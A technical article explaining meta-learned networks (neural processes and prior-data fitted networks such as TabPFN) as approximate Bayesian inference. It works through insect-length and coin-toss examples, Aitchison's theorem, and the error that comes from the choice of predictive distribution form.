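# Meta-learning as approximate Bayesian inference, compared with variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo

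## Background: tasks, priors and the posterior predictive distribution

Meta-learning trains a system on many learning problems so that it becomes better at learning from new data. In the form relevant to statistics, the system is a neural network trained on a very large number of small prediction problems, often simulated ones. Given new data, the trained network produces in a single pass nearly the forecast that Bayes' rule would give. Bayesian inference starts from a probability distribution over what might be true and uses Bayes' rule to revise it as observations arrive. The exact revision usually takes too much computation, so statisticians have long relied on two families of approximation, Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational inference. The trained network is a newer alternative to both.

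### An example with insects

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes meta-learned networks as models of human learning. It uses the example of a biologist who has discovered an insect species. Three specimens measured 16, 12 and 15 cm, and the biologist wants to predict the length of the next one. Predicting lengths for this one species is a *task*, or one learning problem. The three measurements are the *context*, the observations available from the current task.

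Three lengths alone are not enough to determine what to expect, so the example adds two assumptions. The first is that mean lengths across all insect species follow a normal distribution with mean 10 cm and standard deviation 3 cm. This is the *prior*, the distribution from which tasks come. The second is that individuals within a species vary around the species mean with a known standard deviation of 2 cm. This determines the *likelihood*, which is how probable the observed lengths would be for each possible species mean.

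Write θ for the unknown quantities of a task (here one number, the species mean) and D for the context. The prior is then p(θ) and the likelihood p(D | θ). Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the distribution over θ once the biologist has seen the context:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D), with p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The denominator p(D), called the evidence or the marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior's total probability one.

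When both distributions are normal, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add. The prior contributes 1/9 and each measurement 1/4, for a total of 0.861, so the posterior variance is 1/0.861 = 1.16. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean, 10, and the sample mean, 14.33, weighted by precision. The weights are 0.129 and 0.871, which gives a posterior mean of 13.77 cm.

That is a statement about the species mean, and the next insect will not have exactly the mean length. The *posterior predictive distribution* covers the next observation x itself:

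p(x | D) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Each value of θ implies a forecast for x, and the formula averages these forecasts, weighted by the posterior. In the example, the predictive variance is 5.16, the sum of 1.16 from uncertainty about the mean and 4 from variation among individuals, which gives a standard deviation of 2.27 cm. A biologist who treated the mean as known to be 13.77 cm would report a standard deviation of 2 cm and be slightly overconfident.

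| Lengths seen (cm) | Posterior mean (cm) | Posterior variance (cm²) | Predictive standard deviation (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.00 | 9.00 | 3.61 |
| 16 | 14.15 | 2.77 | 2.60 |
| 16, 12 | 13.27 | 1.64 | 2.37 |
| 16, 12, 15 | 13.77 | 1.16 | 2.27 |

More measurements would drive the posterior variance towards zero, but the predictive standard deviation would never fall below 2 cm, because measuring more specimens doesn't reduce the variation between them.

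### Scoring a forecast

We need a way to score forecasts, both to train a network and to measure how good an approximation is. The usual score is the *log loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in nats. The forecast above has a loss of 1.74 nats if the fourth insect measures 14 cm, and 5.49 nats if it measures 20 cm.

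*Entropy* is the average log loss of a forecaster who uses the true distribution p:

H(p) = −E_p[log p(x)]

E_p is the average over outcomes drawn from p. The entropy of the insect forecast is 2.24 nats. The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the unit of measurement (this one would be 2.30 nats higher in millimetres), so only differences between losses are meaningful.

The most important such difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. It is the extra log loss that a forecaster incurs, on average, by using a distribution q when outcomes in fact follow p:

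KL(p || q) = E_p[log p(x) − log q(x)]

Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, define both quantities in the same way. The divergence is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions agree, and is not symmetric. Suppose a colleague ignores the prior, takes the sample mean of 14.33 cm as the truth and forecasts with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Let the exact forecast be the target p and the colleague's forecast be the approximation q. The forward divergence, KL(p || q), is then 0.057 nats, and the reverse divergence, KL(q || p), is 0.045 nats. These values are close because the two forecasts are similar bell curves. If the target has two separate peaks and the approximation is a single bell curve, minimising the forward divergence can give a very different approximation from minimising the reverse.

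### Why the exact answer is usually out of reach

The insect example can be worked out on paper because its prior and likelihood are *conjugate*, meaning that the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior. *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022), a history of Bayesian computation, treats such cases as exceptions. Typically a statistician can write down the product of likelihood and prior but cannot solve the integral p(D), and so knows the posterior only up to an unknown constant. Difficult integrals have been a problem since the subject began. Thomas Bayes's essay, which Richard Price read to the Royal Society in December 1763, dealt with the unknown success probability of a repeated trial. The posterior in that problem has a simple formula, but Bayes wanted the probability that the unknown lies between two given values, and he could solve that integral exactly only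 when successes or failures were few.

A computer can easily evaluate the likelihood at, say, 100 values of one unknown, θ, and add up the results. The same grid for ten unknowns has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, points. Binz and colleagues give this exponential growth as the main reason exact inference fails, and many models have hundreds of unknowns or more. Sometimes even the likelihood has no usable formula. For example, an insect's length depends on climate, genetics and age as well as its species. Nobody could write all that down as a density, but people can still collect samples from it by catching insects and measuring them.

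Three common methods approximate the posterior predictive distribution. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples of θ using a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior, then averages their predictions. Variational inference chooses a manageable family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Meta-learning trains a network in advance on tasks drawn from the prior, and the network then turns any context directly into a predictive distribution.

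In their standard forms, sampling and variational inference start afresh for every data set. The network does almost all of its computation in a single training phase, and Simeone and Romano describe this shift as spreading the computation over all later uses. Inference by a trained function that is reused for every new data set is called *amortised inference*. It is worthwhile only if there are enough later uses or if the answers are needed quickly.

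### Outer loop and inner loop

Meta-learning involves two kinds of learning, at different speeds. The *inner loop* is the learning within one task, such as the step from three measured lengths to a forecast of the fourth. The *outer loop* trains the network's weights across tasks. In one round of the outer loop for the insects, we draw a species mean from the prior, then draw four lengths for that species. We give the network the first three lengths, and it outputs a forecast of the fourth, for instance as the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. We then compute the log loss of that forecast on the actual fourth length and change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. We repeat this with a new species many thousands of times.

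After training, the weights stay fixed, and the inner loop is just a forward pass, one run of the context through the network's layers. This still counts as learning under the definition that Binz and colleagues adopt, because performance on the task improves with experience. The forecast after three lengths is better on average than the forecast after none.

An early experiment illustrates the division. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) trained recurrent networks, which read input step by step and carry an internal state forward, on the sixteen logical functions of two binary inputs. A training run contained 100 stretches of 256 examples, each following one function. With every new input, the network also received the correct answer to the previous one, so it could infer the current function. On test data, with the weights fixed throughout, its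 error jumped whenever the function changed and fell again after about ten examples. A larger network needed roughly 30 examples to learn a new quadratic function of two variables. Of the architectures they tried, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM) succeeded fully.

The outer loop need not produce a whole learning algorithm. It can tune hyperparameters, such as the learning rate of an otherwise ordinary training procedure, or it can choose good initial weights. The best-known method of the latter kind is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. Its inner loop is gradient descent. Given a few examples from a new task, MAML moves the weights from their starting point w to

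w′ = w − α ∇L(w)

where L is the loss on those examples and α the step size. The outer loop then adjusts w so that the loss *after* this step, on fresh examples from the same task, is low.

In MAML, a person chooses the learning rule, and training finds only its starting point. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, make the same distinction, describing MAML's inference step as built in and limited to a few gradient steps. A network that reads the entire context as input has no built-in learning rule. Its weights determine the rule it follows, so the outer loop can change the whole rule. Binz and colleagues restrict their argument to networks of this kind because they regard learning the whole algorithm as the only variant of meta-learning that leads to Bayes-optimal learners.

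### From recurrent networks to prior-data fitted networks

The recurrent networks of 2001, an early form of this approach, learned new functions with fixed weights but had no stated connection to Bayes' rule. *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network that encodes each context point separately, averages the encodings, and outputs a mean and variance for any new input. The paper warned that such networks "do not implement Bayesian inference directly" and that their predictions need not agree with any prior. *Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) added a random hidden variable, trained with a variational bound, so that the network could produce whole functions as samples. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prior-data fitted network, or PFN, which is a transformer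 (the architecture behind today's language models) trained on data sets that a program simulates from an explicit prior. Because the prior is explicit, the exact posterior predictive distribution is well defined, and so is the network's error in approximating it. *Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) later distinguished PFNs from neural processes by their use of simulated data rather than fixed real-world data sets. That is mostly a difference of emphasis, since the first experiment with conditional neural processes also drew new curves from a known prior at every training step. The first version of TabPFN, a series of PFNs for predicting columns in tables, accepted 1,000 rows, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports support for a million.

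### What "Bayes-optimal" means

No learning algorithm is better than another when one averages over every conceivable problem, a result of David Wolpert's that Binz and colleagues take as their starting point. To call a learner optimal therefore requires a statement of which problems count, and how much. *Bayes-optimal* means best on average over a stated prior, under a stated loss. With log loss, the quantity to minimise for a forecaster q is

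R(q) = E[−log q(x | D)]

where the average runs over tasks from the prior, contexts from each task, and the next observation. The forecaster with the lowest R is the posterior predictive distribution. The loss matters as much as the prior does. Under squared error, for example, the best answer to the insect problem is the single number 13.77, and the width of the forecast plays no part.

A forecast with the lowest average loss over tasks can still do worse than another forecast on some of them. In the insect example, an alternative to the exact forecast uses only the three measurements, without the prior. It is a normal distribution centred on the sample mean, with variance 5.33 to allow for the uncertainty of that mean. Averaged over all species in the prior, the exact forecast has the lower loss, 2.240 nats against 2.256. For a species with a true mean of 20 cm, the exact forecast has the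 higher loss, 2.39 nats against 2.26, because the prior pulls it towards 10 cm. The forecast without a prior does better for every species whose mean is more than about 4.4 cm from 10 cm, which is roughly one species in seven.

An optimal forecaster also makes errors that more knowledge of the task would remove. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) call this the context error. It is the loss of the exact posterior predictive distribution minus the loss of a forecaster who knows the task. For the insects, it is 0.589 nats before any measurement and 0.127 nats after three. Only more data from the species can reduce this error, so training a network better does not help.

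Finally, a forecaster is optimal only for a particular prior. Ortega and colleagues explicitly assume that the process generating the data is among the hypotheses the prior covers. Hülskamp and colleagues show that when real tasks follow a different distribution, the best forecaster is the posterior predictive distribution under that distribution. If insect species in fact averaged 15 cm, with the same spread, the best forecast from the three lengths of 16, 12 and 15 cm would be centred on 14.42 cm, and a network trained to answer 13.77 cm would be wrong however well it had been trained.

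## Why training across tasks leads to the Bayesian prediction

Training moves the network towards the Bayesian prediction without applying Bayes' rule or giving the network a posterior to copy. This happens because no other prediction based on the same context has a lower average log loss than the posterior predictive distribution, as Aitchison proved in 1975. Binz and colleagues reprint a short proof because popular textbooks on probabilistic machine learning leave it out.

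### Aitchison's theorem

Suppose a task θ comes from the prior p(θ), and the context D and the next observation x both come from that task. Let r be any rule that turns a context into a probability distribution for x. The theorem states that

E[−log p(x | D)] ≤ E[−log r(x | D)]

where the average runs over θ, D and x together.

To prove it, subtract the left side from the right. The claim becomes that the average of log [p(x | D) / r(x | D)] is never negative. This average gives each combination of θ, D and x the weight p(θ) p(D | θ) p(x | θ). By Bayes' rule, the first two factors equal p(D) p(θ | D). The logarithm does not contain θ, so we can integrate over θ first, and ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ | D) dθ is by definition p(x | D). That leaves

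E[log p(x | D) / r(x | D)] = E_D[KL(p(· | D) || r(· | D))]

where E_D is the average over contexts, weighted by p(D). No KL divergence is negative. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1: with t = r/p, the average of log (r/p) under p is at most the average of r/p − 1, which is at most zero. Equality requires r = p, which completes the proof.

Hülskamp and colleagues add that if the exact forecast has a finite average loss, it is the only minimiser, except on contexts with probability zero under the prior, where a forecaster may predict anything.

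### What the training loss measures

Now let the forecaster be a network with output q(x | D). Müller and colleagues showed that the training loss is the average cross-entropy between the exact prediction and the network's output. Cross-entropy is entropy plus forward KL divergence, so

R(q) = E_D[H(p(· | D))] + E_D[KL(p(· | D) || q(· | D))]

The first term is the average entropy of the exact prediction. It depends on the prior and the size of the context, but not on the network's weights. The second term is the *amortisation error*, the forward KL divergence from the exact prediction to the network's output, averaged over the prior. Any change to the weights that lowers R(q) therefore lowers the amortisation error by the same amount.

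The insect forecast that ignored the prior has an amortisation error of 0.016 nats, the gap between its average loss and that of the exact forecast. For most priors nobody can compute the first term, the entropy, so we can't tell from a single network's loss how far its predictions are from the exact answer. The difference between two losses is still informative because the unknown entropy cancels. Müller and colleagues use this to compare approximations under priors whose exact answer can't be computed.

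*Meta-Learning Probabilistic Inference for Prediction* (Gordon, Bronskill and colleagues, 2018) had derived the same objective in the opposite order. It starts by minimising the average forward divergence between the exact and approximate predictive distributions, and shows that this amounts to maximising the log probability of held-out data. Its network outputs a distribution over the task's unknowns and then averages the forecasts those unknowns imply, whereas a prior-data fitted network outputs the forecast directly.

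### The training algorithm

A prior-data fitted network trains with the outer loop described earlier for the insects. In each round, the program draws a new task, generates a data set from it, and hides one value x. It scores the network's prediction of x by −log q(x | D), adjusts the weights slightly, and discards the data.

Binz and colleagues fit a complete version of the training program into about 30 lines of code. In practice, the program averages the loss over a batch of tasks before each step. Müller and colleagues also hide several values per data set and have the network predict each one separately from the same context. They vary the context size at random because the exact prediction after three observations is a different function from the one after three hundred, and one set of weights has to approximate both. Nagler (2023) reports in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted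 Networks* that the first TabPFN was trained on context sizes spread evenly from 1 to 1,023.

The hidden value can also be a model parameter θ instead of an observation. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) applies the method to models that estimate the proportions of different foods in a diet. The program hides θ and scores the network by −log q(θ | D). The proof above still works with θ in place of x, so the best possible output is the posterior.

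Discarding the data after each round prevents ordinary overfitting. A network trained repeatedly on one fixed dataset can memorise the data's accidental features, so that the network's loss keeps falling on the training data but rises on new data. With a simulator, every task is new, so the loss in each round is also an unbiased estimate of the current network's loss on unseen tasks from the prior.

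Some error remains because the number M of simulated data sets is finite. Nagler expects the weights to approach their best values at a rate of 1/√M. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the weights' distance from those values, so the excess loss should shrink at a rate of 1/M, as Hülskamp and colleagues expect. A hundred times as many data sets should cut this excess loss to about a hundredth. Nagler calls the matter "rather uneventful" because simulated data are easy to generate.

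The algorithm also has to draw samples from p(θ) and p(D | θ) but never has to evaluate them, because the loss contains only the network's own density q. Müller and colleagues contrast this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which requires the value of the posterior density up to a constant, and variational inference, which requires the value of the joint density of θ and D.

A simulator can therefore include influences on an insect's length, such as the weather, even though they would leave the likelihood without a usable formula. Its assumptions are also easy to change. Replacing the normal prior on mean length with an exponential one, which rules out negative means, takes one line of code, but the network then has to train again from the beginning.

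### A coin with an unknown bias

Take a coin whose probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It has landed heads in three of four tosses. The likelihood of a particular sequence with three heads and one tail is θ³(1 − θ), and the exact probability of heads on the fifth toss is

∫ θ⁴(1 − θ) dθ / ∫ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = (1/30) / (1/20) = 2/3

In general, the answer is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2).

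A network can learn to predict 2/3 without computing these integrals. Suppose the program simulates a million coins and tosses each one five times. About 200,000 of them show three heads in the first four tosses, and about 133,000 of those show heads on the hidden fifth toss. If the network gives heads a probability of q for these 200,000 coins, its total loss on them is −133,000 log q − 67,000 log (1 − q), which is lowest at q = 2/3. In each round the network learns only whether the hidden toss was heads or tails, but across rounds with the same context, the hidden tosses follow the posterior predictive distribution. Ortega and colleagues describe such samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

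The observed frequency, 3/4, is too high. Few coins have a very high probability of heads, and many nearly fair coins produce three heads in four by luck. Forecasting 3/4 costs

(2/3) log [(2/3) / (3/4)] + (1/3) log [(1/3) / (1/4)] = 0.017 nats

more on average than forecasting 2/3.

| Heads in four tosses | Share of simulated coins | Exact probability of heads next | Observed frequency | Extra loss from forecasting the frequency (nats) |
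|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 0 | infinite |
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 5/6 | 1 | infinite |

The infinite entries arise because the observed frequency after four heads gives tails a probability of zero, but tails follows one time in six. The lowest loss any network can reach is 0.573 nats, the average entropy of the exact predictions. A network whose only error is to give heads a probability of 3/4 after three heads in four flips has a loss of 0.577 nats. The increase is small partly because the error affects only a fifth of the contexts.

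### Predicting a whole sequence

Ortega and colleagues have a recurrent network predict every value in turn from its memory of the earlier ones, rather than hiding one value. The program adds up the log losses over a sequence of T observations and updates the weights after a batch of sequences. It resets the memory to the same starting state before each sequence. The loss depends on θ only through the observations, so the network can improve its later predictions only by extracting information about the task from earlier observations.

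The sum of the losses has a simple meaning. Probabilities of successive observations multiply, so their logarithms add:

−log q(x₁) − log q(x₂ | x₁) − … − log q(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}) = −log q(x₁, …, x_T)

The total is the log loss of a single forecast for the whole sequence. By the same argument as before, the best such forecast is the evidence p(x₁, …, x_T), the probability of the sequence averaged over the prior. Ortega and colleagues point out that this average adapts as the data arrive, although it may look like a fixed compromise between tasks. At each step, its forecast given the observations so far is the posterior predictive distribution.

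For the coin sequence heads, heads, heads, tails, the exact forecasts give the four outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/5. Their product is 1/20, which equals the integral of θ³(1 − θ) from 0 to 1. The total loss is 3.00 nats, and any other order of three heads and one tail gives the same total.

The sequential view also lets us bound how much a Bayesian forecaster loses by not knowing the task. Suppose the coin is one of 100 known coins, each equally likely. The evidence is the average of the probabilities that the 100 coins give to the sequence, so it is at least 1/100 of the probability under the true coin. The Bayesian's total loss is therefore at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats, more than the loss of someone who knows the coin, however long the sequence. Averaged over T tosses, the extra loss is at most 4.6/T nats per toss.

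### The premises, one by one

The theorem describes the best possible forecaster. Five further premises are needed before a trained network can count as close to it.

The training loss must be a *strictly proper* scoring rule, meaning that its average is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true distribution. Log loss meets this condition, and so does squared error on the forecast probability, which after three heads in four tosses also has its minimum at 2/3. Absolute error does not. If q is the forecast probability of heads, its average in the same example is 2/3 − q/3, which is lowest at q = 1, so a network trained on it would learn to forecast heads with certainty. The argument therefore works for any strictly proper scoring rule, although the split into entropy and KL divergence holds only for log loss.

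Training across tasks is suitable only if the user wants a low average loss over the prior. The loss weights each context by its probability, so an error of 1 nat on a context that turns up once in a million tasks adds only a millionth of a nat to the average. A network can therefore have a low average loss and still make large errors on rare contexts. Hülskamp and colleagues saw this effect when they compared networks with a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run. A network trained on evenly spread context sizes deviated from the chain on small contexts, and one trained mostly on small contexts deviated on large ones. Ortega and colleagues add that an average doesn't reflect how much the losses vary between tasks. They suggest that reweighting the tasks according to the network's performance, which amounts to changing the prior, could produce more cautious forecasts.

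The network must also be able to express the exact answer. Müller and colleagues prove that if some setting of the weights reproduces the posterior predictive distribution, then the weights that minimize the loss reproduce it too. Nagler thinks this condition usually fails. When it does, the loss is minimized by the closest approximation the network can express, measured by forward KL divergence. How close that is depends first of all on the functional form of the network's predictions.

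Even if a good setting of the weights exists, training may not find it. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees it will, and the support is experimental. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found that trained networks behaved like exact solutions on prediction problems and on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. They also showed that a Bayes-optimal agent is a fixed point of the training process, which means that training stays at the optimum once it gets there, but not that training from random weights reaches it.

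The last premise is that the prior assigns some probability to the context. If a network is trained only on sequences of up to ten tosses, its loss doesn't depend on what it outputs for a sequence of eleven, so the theorem doesn't constrain that output. Nagler sees no reason to expect Bayesian behaviour at context sizes absent from training, although TabPFN's predictions keep improving on contexts larger than those it was trained on.

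### Priors that nobody can write down

Binz and colleagues argue that because the algorithm needs only samples, it works even when nobody can state the inference problem. They use Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, in which all the alternatives and their probabilities are known, and large worlds, in which the prior or the likelihood cannot be identified. Their example is Lucas and colleagues' 2015 Bayesian model of how people learn functions. Its prior assigned a probability of 98.8% to linear functions, 1.1% to quadratic functions and 0.1% to other non-linear functions. The model fitted the data well, but nobody knows how often such functions occur in the world.

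In the insect example, Binz and colleagues propose replacing the simulator with a large database of measured species. A network could train directly on the database, so no one would have to write a formula for the prior or the likelihood. Gordon and colleagues had already noted that their objective learns the prior implicitly. Binz and colleagues go further and call the ability to build Bayes-optimal learners for large worlds "a unique feature" of meta-learning.

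Calderan and Visalli (2024), in *Challenges of meta-learning and rational analysis in large worlds*, object that the choices of training tasks, optimiser and initial weights are themselves priors, and need as much justification as any other prior. They also reject the claim that meta-learning is unique, because hierarchical Bayesian models also estimate their priors from data, and approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps the parameter values whose simulated data resemble the real data, also works without a likelihood formula. A network needs retraining whenever the environment departs from its training tasks, which in their view confines it to small worlds.

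Aitchison's theorem supports the main objection because it shows that the forecast with the lowest loss is the posterior predictive distribution under whatever process supplied the tasks, even if no one can write that process down. For example, a network trained on tasks from a database made up mostly of beetle records learns a prior that mostly reflects beetles.

In *Meta-learning*, their reply to critics, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) concede that meta-learned models have priors. But they argue that these models need only samples from the prior, not an explicit expression for it, so researchers can measure a prior. Kumar and colleagues (2022) had participants generate tasks that reflect their own expectations, and Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had a language model write realistic classification problems. Hierarchical models can also learn a prior, Binz and colleagues add, but only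 within a class of functions fixed beforehand. Other critics consider it an advantage of Bayesian models that they force researchers to state their assumptions. Binz and colleagues answer that a researcher can just as well state a data-generating distribution, sample from it, train a network and compare the result with rival models.

The reply makes a good case that sampling is a weaker requirement than writing down a density, but other simulation-based methods share this advantage, so meta-learning is not unique in avoiding the likelihood. Training on a finite database also lacks the protection against overfitting that a simulator gives. A network that makes enough passes over a database of 500 species can learn to treat every new insect as a member of one of those 500. Researchers can limit this by stopping training early or using a smaller network, but then the assumptions about unmeasured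 species depend on training details that nobody chose for biological reasons, whereas researchers make such assumptions explicitly in a hierarchical model.

Nagler interprets the prior as a distribution over tasks on which the predictor should do well, and the network as a predictor tuned for those tasks in advance. This interpretation does not require anyone to believe that nature draws tasks from the prior. Someone still has to choose the tasks, however, and even a large collection of past tasks gives little guidance about a kind of task it does not contain.

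## The form of the predictive distribution and the error it causes

Aitchison's theorem compares all possible forecasts. A network, however, outputs a fixed-length list of numbers, and its designers must decide beforehand how those numbers describe a distribution, a choice called the *predictive functional form*. If the exact prediction lies outside the family of distributions this form can represent, the amortisation error stays above zero however well the network is trained. We can define the *form error* as the amortisation error that remains when the network outputs the best member of the family for every context.

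### From network outputs to a distribution

The simplest form is a normal distribution. The insect network of Binz and colleagues outputs an expected length and a standard deviation. A standard deviation must be positive, so designers usually pass the raw output z through a function that returns only positive values, such as softplus, log(1 + e^z).

A *mixture* adds several normal densities with weights that sum to one, which allows several peaks or heavier tails. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) describes a network that forecasts with a mixture of five normals, each with a weight, a mean and a standard deviation, so each forecast takes fifteen numbers. A softmax, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides by their sum, produces the weights. Softplus and a clipping step keep every standard deviation between 0.02 and 2.0, which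 further restricts the form of the distribution. Each mean is expressed as an offset from the most recent outcome. The offsets start at zero, so before training the network forecasts no change.

Instead of a density, a network can output *quantiles*, the values below which given fractions of the distribution lie. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, present a network for tabular data that outputs 999 of them, at levels 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999. They train it on the pinball loss. For a predicted quantile Q at level α and an outcome x, this is

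α(x − Q) if x ≥ Q, and (1 − α)(Q − x) if x < Q

Raising Q slightly increases the loss by 1 − α per unit when the outcome falls below Q and reduces it by α per unit when the outcome falls above. These effects balance on average when the outcome falls below Q with probability α, so the best Q is the true quantile. For example, the 95% quantile of the exact insect forecast after three lengths is 17.5 cm. With Q at that value, the loss is 0.95 × 2.5 = 2.4 for an insect of 20 cm and 0.05 × 3.5 = 0.18 for one of 14 cm.

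To turn the 999 quantiles into a distribution, Qu and colleagues first sort them, because separate outputs can come out in the wrong order. They report that this is rare. They then spread the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles and attach an exponential tail at each end, with a scale estimated from the 20 outermost quantiles on that side.

Müller and colleagues divided the range of x into bins and had the network output one score per bin. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and dividing each by its bin's width gives a density shaped like a bar chart, which they named the *Riemann distribution*. Using a large simulated sample, they set the bin edges so that every bin has the same probability under the prior. If outcomes are unbounded, half of a normal curve replaces the outermost bar on each side, scaled so that half of its probability falls inside the original bin.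 The network controls how much probability the tail receives, but the bin's width determines how quickly the tail falls off.

| Output | Numbers per forecast | Fixed in advance | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | the bell shape | normal |
| Mixture of five normals | 15 | the number and shape of the components | normal |
| Quantiles in TabICLv2 | 999 | the probability between neighbouring values | exponential |
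| Bins of Müller and colleagues | one per bin | the bin edges | half-normal |

The quantile output is trained on the pinball loss, whereas the other three are trained on log loss. Averaged over all levels, the pinball loss is half the continuous ranked probability score, which is also strictly proper. When the exact prediction has cumulative distribution F, a forecast with cumulative distribution G has an extra ranked score of ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx on average. The exact prediction still minimises the expected loss, but the training loss no longer measures the amortisation error. A forecast that gives zero density to a region with probability 0.001 under the exact prediction has infinite expected log loss, but its extra loss under the ranked score can be tiny.

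### How far the form explains the approximation

Binz and colleagues say that meta-learned inference is approximate because someone has to choose a form for the predictive distribution, and the true one may have a different form. They compare this with variational inference, which requires choosing a form for the posterior. In a footnote they add that a mixture of normals or a distribution over small bins would reduce the error.

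This reason doesn't apply to their main example. With a normal prior and a known standard deviation within species, the exact prediction for the next insect is also normal, so a network with two outputs can represent it. Any remaining error comes from the network and its training.

The form error doesn't arise for outcomes with a finite number of categories either. A forecast for a coin is one probability, and a single output between 0 and 1 covers every possible forecast. With more categories, a softmax can come arbitrarily close to any set of probabilities. The output's design can still reintroduce the error. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a classifier that averages the labels of the context rows, weighted by how well each row matches the new one. A category that is absent from the context can receive only the small minimum probability left by a clipping step. After four heads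 in four tosses, such an output couldn't give tails its exact predictive probability, 1/6. This probably matters little for tables, because users rarely ask about categories that never occur in their data.

The claim by Binz and colleagues is therefore best read as applying to continuous outcomes whose exact predictive distribution has an unknown or awkward shape. The size of the error depends on that shape, and we can calculate it when the output is a normal distribution.

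### The best normal output

Let the exact prediction p have mean μ and variance v, and let the network output a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². The average log loss under p is

½ log(2πs²) + [v + (μ − m)²] / (2s²)

The exact prediction enters this expression only through its mean and variance. For any s, the best m is μ. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero then gives s² = v. The best normal output therefore has exactly the right mean and variance, and its average loss is ½ log(2πev). Subtracting the entropy of p leaves

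form error = ½ log(2πev) − H(p)

The form error does not depend on the network's weights, so training cannot reduce it. The normal has the highest entropy of all distributions with variance v, so the form error is zero only if p is normal.

The total error of an imperfect network splits neatly in two:

KL(p || N(m, s²)) = KL(p || N(μ, v)) + KL(N(μ, v) || N(m, s²))

The first term on the right is the form error. The second measures how far the network's mean and variance are from the exact ones, and training can reduce only this term.

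A normal output can have the right mean and standard deviation and still get the shape badly wrong. Suppose that the males of an insect species average 10 cm in length and the females 20 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and that the next specimen is equally likely to be male or female. The exact prediction has two narrow peaks. The best normal output has a mean of 15 cm and a standard deviation of 5.1 cm. It assigns a probability of 16% to lengths between 14 and 16 cm, where there are almost no insects, and its form error is 0.94 nats. More specimens would not reduce this error, because the calculation already assumes that the biologist knows both averages exactly. A mixture of two normals would have no form error.

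### When the variance is unknown

The insect example assumed that the biologist knows how much individuals vary within a species. If the biologist doesn't, the exact prediction averages normal distributions of different widths. Under the standard conjugate prior for an unknown mean and variance, this average is a Student t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its shape depends on a number called the degrees of freedom, which increases by one with each new measurement. When that number is small, extreme values are much more likely than under a normal distribution.

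The best normal output again has the same mean and variance as the forecast. Its form error depends only on the forecast's degrees of freedom, not on the forecast's centre or scale. The table uses a prior that gives the forecast three degrees of freedom before any measurement.

| Specimens measured | Degrees of freedom | Form error of a normal output (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.084 |
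| 2 | 5 | 0.047 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.009 |

An error of 0.195 nats is large compared with the example with a known variance, where ignoring the prior altogether caused an error of only 0.016 nats. But two measurements remove about three quarters of the larger error, and little remains after seven. A network with a normal output would therefore do worst on the smallest contexts, where the prior also matters most.

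The exact prediction has infinite variance when it has one or two degrees of freedom, so every normal output has an infinite average log loss. If the prior starts at one degree of freedom, this loss remains infinite until two measurements have been made.

### An exponential prior on the mean length

The posterior under the exponential prior on mean length mentioned earlier has a simple analytical expression. Binz and colleagues, however, use this prior to illustrate intractable inference and write that such an expression is impossible to find.

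Let the exponential prior have a mean of 10 cm, so that its density is proportional to e^(−θ/10) for positive θ, and keep the standard deviation of 2 cm within species. For the lengths 16, 12 and 15 cm, the likelihood as a function of θ is a normal curve with centre 14.33 and variance 4/3. The logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

−(θ − 14.33)² / (2 × 4/3) − θ/10

Adding a straight line to a parabola moves the parabola without changing its width. Completing the square shows that the centre moves down by (4/3)/10 = 0.13. The posterior is therefore a normal distribution with centre 14.2 cm and standard deviation 1.155 cm, cut off at zero. The cut is more than twelve standard deviations below the centre, so it removes less than 10⁻³⁴ of the probability.

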